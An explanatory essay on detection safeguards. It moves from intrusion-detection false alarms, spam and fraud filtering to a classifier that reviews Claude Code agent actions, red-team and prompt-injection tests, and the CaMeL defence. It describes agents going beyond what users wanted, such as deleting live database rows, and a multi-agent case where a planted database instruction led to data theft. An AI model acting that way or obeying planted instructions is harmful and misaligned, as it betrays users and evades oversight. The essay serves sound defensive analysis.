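One of Denning's tests for "too large" uses the average and the standard deviation. Suppose an employee prints an average of 20 pages a day, with a standard deviation of 5. If the limit is four standard deviations above the average, the alarm sounds above 40 pages. By a theorem called Chebyshev's inequality, no more than 1 in 16 observations will fall outside such a limit, whatever the shape of the data. If the data follow a normal curve, only about 1 in 16,000 will. A million harmless observations would then produce about 63 false alarms, rather than as many as 62,500. Computer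 activity often comes in irregular bursts, so a designer can't count on the smaller number.

A signature is a rule that describes a known attack, such as a particular string of text sent to a particular kind of server. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes the trade-off between signatures and anomaly detection. Signatures have difficulty detecting new attacks, and engineers must keep adding more signatures. Anomaly detection can in principle catch new attacks and employees who misuse their access, but an attacker may be able to gradually train the system to treat malicious behaviour as normal.

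### Twenty malicious records in a million

Axelsson's main argument concerns false alarms. He imagined a small network with a few dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The computers produce a million audit records a day. There are two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are malicious. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are true:

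share of alarms that are true = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose the detector catches 70% of the malicious records, which is 14 of the 20.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
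| 1 in 100 | 14 | 10,000 | 0.14% |

If 20 of every million records are malicious, a detector that catches 14 of them and judges 99.9% of harmless records correctly will still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so nearly 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Reducing false alarms improves this share more than catching more attacks does. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of the detector's alarms would be true. Catching all 20 malicious records would raise that to only 67%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 93%.

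Axelsson counted alarms per event, treating ten records as one event. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Nobody had yet tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would lose faith in a device that was wrong half the time.

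The same arithmetic applies to rules, so it is a reason to prefer them only if their false-alarm rates are lower. When Axelsson compared published test results, the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his imaginary network, though these results came from only one study of two programs. The best signature detector in a large test sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, came close to what he required. But the signature detectors in that test were far worse at catching attacks that were new to them. Axelsson also suspected that the test made their false-alarm rates look too low, because the harmless traffic had stayed the same.

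Two other programs also came close to his requirement, and both had learned from examples of the sequences of requests that software makes to the operating system. So the evidence in 2000 counted against some anomaly detectors, but much less clearly against learned detectors in general.

### Why the research stayed in the laboratory

Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) gave several reasons why network operators used almost none of the many machine-learning detectors that researchers had published.

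Errors do more harm in attack detection than in product recommendation. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and one missed attack can do serious damage, whereas an online shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing.

Good training data is also scarce. To learn what normal traffic looks like, a program needs traffic without attacks, and nobody can be sure that a real network's traffic is clean. Companies rarely share theirs because it contains private information. Many researchers were therefore still using simulated data from the 1998 and 1999 DARPA tests a decade later. Real traffic also varies enormously and is full of harmless oddities, such as malformed messages from faulty software.

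Alarms from anomaly detectors are also harder to interpret. An analyst can look up a signature to see which attack it describes, but an anomaly alarm may indicate only that a machine has sent an unusual amount of data. The analyst must then find out whether someone is stealing files or making a backup.

Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of activity. The history of anomaly detection is therefore a limited guide to other probabilistic safeguards. A classifier trained on examples of both harmful and harmless actions has an easier task than a program trained only on normal activity, which must treat anything unusual as suspicious. Sommer and Paxson still recommended machine learning for narrow security tasks with a clearly defined threat.

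### The people who answer the alarms

Large organisations have security operations centres, where analysts decide which alarms come from real attacks. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Five said that their tools often miss attacks and six disagreed.

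The interviews showed that most of these "false" alarms were correct matches. The rule had found what it was written to find, but the organisation had a legitimate reason to allow it. For example, a rule may flag an insecure version of Java that a company knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Analysts call these alarms benign triggers. The false alerts about the Docker socket on Amazon's cloud were also benign triggers.

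Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million alerts from four years of network monitoring at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The monitoring software looked for events that matched pre-defined rules. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. If the team had split all the alerts evenly over an eight-hour day, each member would have had 2 to 11 seconds per alert. In practice, an automatic system began dealing with some of the alerts in 2020.

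Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks, far below the 1.4% that Axelsson's formula gives for a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Another 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% were attacks that had failed. The comparison is rough, because an alert about a failed attack isn't really false, and this centre's network is unusually open to outsiders. The rules also missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, which could not be detected from the network alerts at all.

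Too many alarms can make people ignore a correct one. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new $1.6 million detection tool spotted the malware and that Target's security team in Bangalore alerted Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Many security teams do the same because they expect false alarms and don't want one to interrupt the business.

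Analysts are less hostile to machine learning than this history might suggest. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, who generally wanted machine learning to work alongside rules, not replace them. They found its output hard to interpret, but they didn't always find rules easier. Only a few considered a tool's resistance to deliberate attack a key factor in choosing it. The best argument for discounting probabilistic safeguards, that attackers will search for the gaps, was therefore not their main consideration.

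Analysts can't always explain their verdicts either. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of one security operations centre judged real alarms from their workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. It seems inconsistent to reject a classifier because its output comes without an explanation while relying on people who often can't explain their decisions. Still, a manager can ask an analyst to investigate further, and an unexplained score doesn't show the analyst where to start.

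### "You cannot roll the dice"

Large language models have revived the argument over anomaly detection. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security centres at 17 organisations, all of whom had used such models. About half of them could imagine a model finding anomalies in a system's records and raising alarms by itself, but they doubted this was feasible. One objection was the quantity of data, and another was that raising alarms requires a deterministic method. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one participant, whose job is to attack systems to test them.

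Taken literally, this is an objection to any method that relies on probability, whatever its error rate. Other participants' objections came from experience. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large, encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Denning's method could easily make the same mistake if the profile didn't include the backups.

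Participants also worried more about misses than staff in earlier studies had, because they expected tired or inexperienced colleagues to accept a model's output without checking it. A majority wanted models tuned to produce false alarms rather than misses, with a person making the final decision. Axelsson's calculation suggests that this could undermine the person's review if there are too many false alarms to check. Despite their doubts, many participants were keen to adopt the models because they felt competitors and attackers were already doing so. The study may overstate this enthusiasm, since it recruited volunteers who already used the technology.

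Security experts do not seem to favor a safeguard simply because it is rigid. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had experts judge fixed rules that a language model had written for Snort, a widely used program that checks network traffic against signatures. The experts gave only 37.5% of the rules a positive assessment, complaining that some named the wrong port or were so general that they would flag ordinary file transfers. Their average trust in letting the system deploy rules without review was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

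A rule written by a model would still produce the same result every time, but that didn't satisfy these experts. They wanted to know what the rule would catch and how many false alarms it would raise, which are the right questions to ask about a classifier too. The evidence is thin because only 10 of the 137 people contacted completed the study, several had just a year of experience, and the model was an older one that anyone can download. They may also have distrusted the model rather than the rules.

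### Spam, stolen cards and stolen passwords

Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, spent about six months writing software that looked for individual features of spam before he tried statistics, as he describes in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Simple rules worked surprisingly well at first. Looking for the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and flagged only 1.2% of the legitimate messages. But the last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and as he made the rules stricter, they blocked more legitimate mail.

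His statistical filter counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. From these counts it gave each word a probability of indicating spam, and it combined the 15 most telling words in a new message using Bayes' rule. If one word indicates spam with a probability of 0.97 and another with 0.99, the two together give:

(0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9997

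This treats the words as independent, which they aren't, but the filter still worked. Graham reported that it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. Even if all 4,000 legitimate messages were fair tests, the rule of three would let us conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate was below about 1 in 1,300. Google later reported consistent results at a much larger scale. In 2015 it said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, and that under 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder.

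Banks had made the change even earlier. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994), Sushmita Ghosh and Douglas Reilly trained a network on past card transactions that a bank had labelled as honest or fraudulent, and tested it on all account activity from the following two months. It detected about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the rule-based procedures, with one-twentieth of the false alarms. Reilly's company sold neural networks, so he had an interest in a good result, but Mellon Bank installed the system. Because the probabilistic safeguard did better than the rigid one on both kinds of error, the bank didn't have to weigh missed frauds against false alarms.

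Large websites use statistics to estimate how suspicious each login attempt is, based on details such as its location and device, and ask for further proof of identity if the risk looks high. Periwinkle Doerfler and colleagues studied these requests, called login challenges, at Google in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), using more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts. Challenges that required the user's own device, such as a phone, stopped every automated attempt and over 94% of those that began with phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into giving up a password. Challenges that asked about something the user knows stopped as few as 10% of the phishing attempts.

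These figures cover only sign-ins that Google challenged, so they don't show how many hijackers the risk score missed. Doerfler and colleagues also found that 52% of legitimate users who were challenged initially failed to sign in, but 97% of all those challenged got into their accounts within a short time.

### What made statistics acceptable

Base rates partly explain why statistical detection succeeded against spammers, card thieves and hijackers but struggled against network intrusions. The presence of an adversary can't explain the difference, because those groups also adapt to the defences they meet. To show the effect of base rates, the table applies one detector, which catches 70% of harmful events and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, to three sets of a million events.

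| Harmful events per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Axelsson's network) | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| 500,000 (half of all mail is spam) | 350,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

Because spam is far more common than intrusions, a detector that would overwhelm a security officer with false alarms would make a very precise spam filter, though it would miss a good deal of spam. But banks rely heavily on statistical scores to detect card fraud, which is also rare. The European Central Bank put it at 0.028% of the value of card payments in 2021.

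Banks can use anomaly detection because a false alarm costs them little. Suppose that 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 70% of them but also flags 1% of legitimate payments. It raises 700 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 15 is true. If each fraud costs $200, and texting a customer to confirm a payment costs $2 including the annoyance, the bank prevents $140,000 of fraud for about $21,000. If an analyst instead had to spend 20 minutes on each alarm, the 10,690 alarms would take nearly 3,600 hours.

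Engineers can often make false alarms less harmful by changing what happens after an alarm. A message wrongly sent to the spam folder can still be retrieved, and a legitimate user who is asked for extra proof of identity can usually still log in. An analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed made a similar argument about automatic responses in a security centre. Wrongly locking an account is "not a big deal", the analyst said, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The analyst considered slow action the greater risk. Wrongly disconnecting a hospital's server, however, could do serious harm.

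Intrusion detectors also get less feedback than spam filters and fraud detectors. People who use email correct the filter when they mark a message as spam or move one out of the spam folder, and cardholders complain about payments they didn't make. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, Yang and colleagues had only 11 successful attacks in four years of alerts, far too few to train a classifier or even to measure how well one works. If four of 11 attacks escape detection, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Benign triggers and failed attacks make learning harder still, because they can look much like successful attacks in the data.

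Finally, a bank can count both kinds of error in money. It can set the threshold of its fraud score where the combined cost of missed frauds and interrupted payments is lowest and treat the remaining fraud as a business expense, so nobody has to defend each missed fraud as a personal failure. A company can't easily estimate the cost of its next intrusion, and a single one may cost more than years of false alarms.

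### Prejudice or experience?

Security staff seem to have been slow to adopt anomaly detection mostly because of their experience with it. The detectors raised too many false alarms, offered little explanation and had rarely been tested on realistic traffic, which were good reasons to avoid them. Where conditions were better, engineers adopted statistical detection within a few years of it becoming practical, and Graham did so after seriously trying rules. In laboratory experiments, security professionals prefer certainty about as much as other people do, but that preference can't have been decisive, because banks gave up their rules in the 1990s.

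Some of the resistance looks like prejudice. Security teams have put up with rules that produced thousands of useless alerts for every useful one, and have dismissed the alerts as a nuisance without concluding that rules don't work. When an anomaly detector produced too many false alarms, people tended to blame the method. People who object to rolling dice also treat chance as disqualifying in itself. No study has separated these attitudes from the effects of experience, so we don't know exactly how much each contributed.

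Experience with one kind of system can also mislead people about another. An engineer who spent years closing false alarms from an anomaly detector has learned how hard it is to detect very rare attacks without labelled examples. That lesson applies poorly to a classifier trained on thousands of examples of harm, especially if a false alarm only prompts the user for confirmation.

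## What happened when a classifier was compared with human approval of an AI agent's actions?

Asking a user to confirm an AI agent's actions helps only if the user notices the dangerous ones. In a test that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved most of the dangerous commands, while a classifier stopped most of them.

The test concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. It used to ask the user before taking most of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode had been optional since March.

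Requiring an agent to ask before each action is a rigid procedure, because the same kind of action always produces the same question. But the person answering may read the command closely or approve it without looking, so the procedure as a whole has a miss rate, even if nobody has measured it.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode still contains many fixed rules. Anthropic describes a set order of checks, in which the first one that applies usually decides the outcome. Claude Code starts with the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask the user. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder. Almost everything else, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), goes to the classifier.

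The classifier is a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and then takes a more careful look at anything it flagged. In March, the second check cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

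In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and hidden instructions in a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier may also lack relevant information, such as whose job the agent is about to cancel.

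When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm often leads only to a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This only loosely limits a persistent agent. If each dangerous command had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of the first three would get through about 30% of the time.

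Users can forbid the same action with a rigid rule or through the probabilistic classifier. If they tell the agent "don't push", meaning don't upload code, the classifier will treat that as a reason to block uploads. But it rereads the conversation at every check, so it can lose the instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule "for a hard guarantee".

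### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many mostly harmless actions pay less and less attention, a problem that is known as approval fatigue and is older than AI agents. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) observed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps that displayed permission warnings, and found that they heeded the warnings much less by the end. Temple University reports that by then only 55% of those who saw unchanging warnings were still acting safely, compared with nearly 80% of those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

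Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. An attentive user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but people may disagree with plans more often than with single commands.

The exceptions users wrote into their own rules are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed programs in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a program can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Many people who were nominally approving each action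 had therefore stopped doing so. While auto mode is on, it suspends the broadest of these exceptions because they would let commands skip the classifier.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was still 61%.

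Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long each person had used agents.

### One dangerous command per session

For its controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

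The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both stopped 137 commands, the classifier alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and human approval would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

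People caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If human and classifier failures had been independent, people should have caught about 16 of the 116. So commands that get past the classifier also seem to be harder for people to recognise, much as some inputs cause several separately written programs to fail.

The results also suggest that letting users overrule the classifier is risky, since the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. If Claude Code had asked them about each blocked command and accepted their answers, it would have stopped only 137. People would presumably look more carefully at a request that came with a warning, but the study didn't test this.

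The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

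The artificial setting may explain some of the misses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if the agent had deleted a database. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful, but even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only 54%. To match the classifier, they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

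Anthropic, which makes auto mode, also ran the study and gains if customers trust the product. Its announcement describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge whether they were a kind the classifier handles especially well.

Independent research also finds that people review agents' work poorly, but suggests that they can do better than the testers did. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. In the first round, participants fixed 28% of the defects. They then saw how their solutions had performed, and fixed 51% in the second round. Each round had only about 35 tasks with a defect, so chance may account for some of the improvement. In 79% of the failures, participants had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out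 of 5. They were checking finished code and had time to test it, which is a different task from judging a single command in the middle of other work.

### Adding the false alarms

The controlled study's published results cover only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also has to include false alarms and the time approval takes.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous, as in the earlier example of a rule and a classifier. At the rates in the study, people would miss between 8 and 9 of the 10, and the classifier would miss about 1. If the classifier's false-alarm rate is still the 0.4% that Anthropic measured in March, it would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. Most of those blocks would just make the agent retry, while people who spent five seconds on each of the 10,000 requests would need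 nearly 14 hours. On these assumptions, the classifier leaves less expected harm and is less of a burden, unless a false alarm is far more disruptive than a retry usually is.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

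These sessions involved real work, so mistakes could have real consequences. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have based that choice on how dangerous the task was. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the technology company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions carry more risk of serious harm to begin with, and the comparison makes auto mode look safer than it is.

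The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both. The session data are consistent with the controlled study but would be weak evidence on their own.

### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. In that test, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

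The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the classifier learned more than the examples. The figures come from Anthropic, though. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations but doesn't include any miss rates. Anthropic also warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

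Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic with 72 scenarios, each run 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, this suggests a success rate below about 0.4% per attempt. But runs of the same scenario are likely to be similar. If each scenario counts as a single trial, the limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like these, which the testers had developed against an older Claude model.

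The test also shows little about what the classifier contributed, because the models themselves resist these attacks well. With permission checks turned off and no classifier, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest models. If three models each faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, and a fall from two to none could easily be chance.

Without an automatic reviewer, the same attacks succeeded more often against Codex, a rival agent from OpenAI, so a reviewer could prevent more of them. They succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its reviewer was on, a reduction of about 70%. However, OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

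### When nobody has stated the limits

The planted commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous. Many of an agent's mistakes are dangerous only because of what the user meant, and the classifier does much worse on these. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Code on tasks that deliberately leave the user's permission unclear in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). The tasks come from a benchmark in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode by a different team, Ji, Li and colleagues. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose files it may delete.

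Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits and blocked 19 of 52 that stayed within them. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions two more times, it approved 10 in one run and 16 in the other.

The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change. Misses fell from 67% to 8%, and false alarms from 42% to 2%. Most of the errors had therefore come from missing information. Across the three agents in the study, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

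Users reviewing an action know what they wanted done, but Anthropic's testers were working on tasks that weren't their own, so the 13.6% may underestimate how well people catch this kind of mistake. Nobody has made the comparison, because Yang and colleagues didn't test people, and 24 actions are too few for a precise miss rate.

### Willison's two answers

Simon Willison considers 99% a failing grade against attackers. When auto mode first appeared, he rejected its protection against prompt injection. He wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he remained "unconvinced" by defences that rely on AI, "since they're non-deterministic by nature". He wanted his agents to run in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict their access to files and the internet.

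After Anthropic published its study, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and resolved to find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

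The two responses are consistent, because in March he was comparing auto mode with a sandbox and in August with human approval. His objection that AI defences are non-deterministic also applies to human approval, and the testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the classifier. The 11% that the classifier let through is a good reason to limit what an agent can reach, but not to go back to asking the user about everything.

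Later in August, an outside researcher reported a working attack on auto mode, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. In March, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully approving every action manually. The August study showed how rare such care is among people who answer one request after another, but it didn't measure how well an engineer checks a few serious changes to a familiar system.

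## Which parts of AI oversight should be rigid, and which probabilistic?

Auto mode combines rigid and probabilistic safeguards, as do many other designs for overseeing AI agents. Researchers disagree mainly about how much to leave to the probabilistic safeguards, and whether they should ever be the last defence against an attacker.

### A plan that an attacker can't rewrite

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL to give guarantees against prompt injection (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). They assume that hidden instructions will sometimes fool a language model, so CaMeL limits what a fooled model can do. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the design using the example of a user who wants an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a meeting reminder.

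1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it send or delete anything.
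4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. It treats the address as untrusted because it came from an email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a fixed policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

In 2023, Willison had proposed using two models, but without the last two steps. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that in his design, a hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would follow its plan exactly and send the message to the attacker.

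CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, though it can affect which branch runs. Whether untrusted text can put a harmful value into an existing step depends on policies that somebody has to write and maintain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and they note that users may tire of approving exceptions. The fifth step can hand the decision back to a person, which the Claude Code study showed may give little protection.

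### What the guarantee costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent divides professional tasks among four specialised ones. The study ran 112 tasks with five models. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

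Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, whereas an ordinary agent can adjust to what a tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output so the models could plan at all. The stronger models lost less, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

CaMeL's measured benefit was also smaller for strong models. On an extended version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. But most of that 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

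Suppose a company is deciding whether to use CaMeL for an agent that performs 100,000 tasks and faces an attack in 100 of them. At Fable 5's rate, 1.5 attacks would succeed on average without CaMeL. If CaMeL stops every attack but lowers the completion rate by 13.4 points, 13,400 more tasks would go unfinished. By this rough calculation, CaMeL is worthwhile only if one successful attack does as much harm as about 9,000 unfinished tasks. That might be true of a stolen customer database but not of a corrupted calendar entry.

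This calculation combines results from two benchmarks and assumes the 1.5% rate is accurate, but such rates change with the attacks used. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, 0.3% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1.8% of the generated ones, although the fixed set succeeded more often against GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried, and this is the main benefit the company would get in exchange for its 13,400 tasks.

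### Three guaranteed agents, one stolen file

A guarantee for each agent in a group is not a guarantee for the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One coordinated the others, one read a database, and one sent notifications. The user asked the system to send a summary of some job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

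The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model wrote a plan that included the theft, even though no agent had broken its own guarantee.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contained a tool's output. None of the attacks then succeeded against any of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, the fix lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average. They ran these tests without any policies on values, so the results concern only the protection of the plan.

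### Taking something away from the agent

Giving an agent less to misuse provides a simpler guarantee. For example, Willison's remedy is to remove one part of the lethal trifecta, and the function lost depends on which part is removed. An email assistant without untrusted content can't read incoming mail, and one without private data can't search the user's archive. An assistant without outward communication can still read, search and draft replies, but the user has to press "send".

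Removing one of the three parts protects only against data theft, because other kinds of harm don't need all three. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete files might delete files on a stranger's instructions, even if it can't send anything out. The removal also has to be complete, and designers can easily overlook a way for data to leave, as in Microsoft's case of the image address that carried private data.

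Other restrictions also trade usefulness for safety. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs all stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. An agent limited to a short list of actions is much easier to protect, but most people want agents because they can do things nobody listed in advance.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by NCSC technical director David C, warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its privileges.

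David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. They should then make attacks harder, for example by marking outside text as data, and monitor the system. An attacker will probably need several tries, so a failed attempt to use a tool may be an early warning. The post also passes on the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

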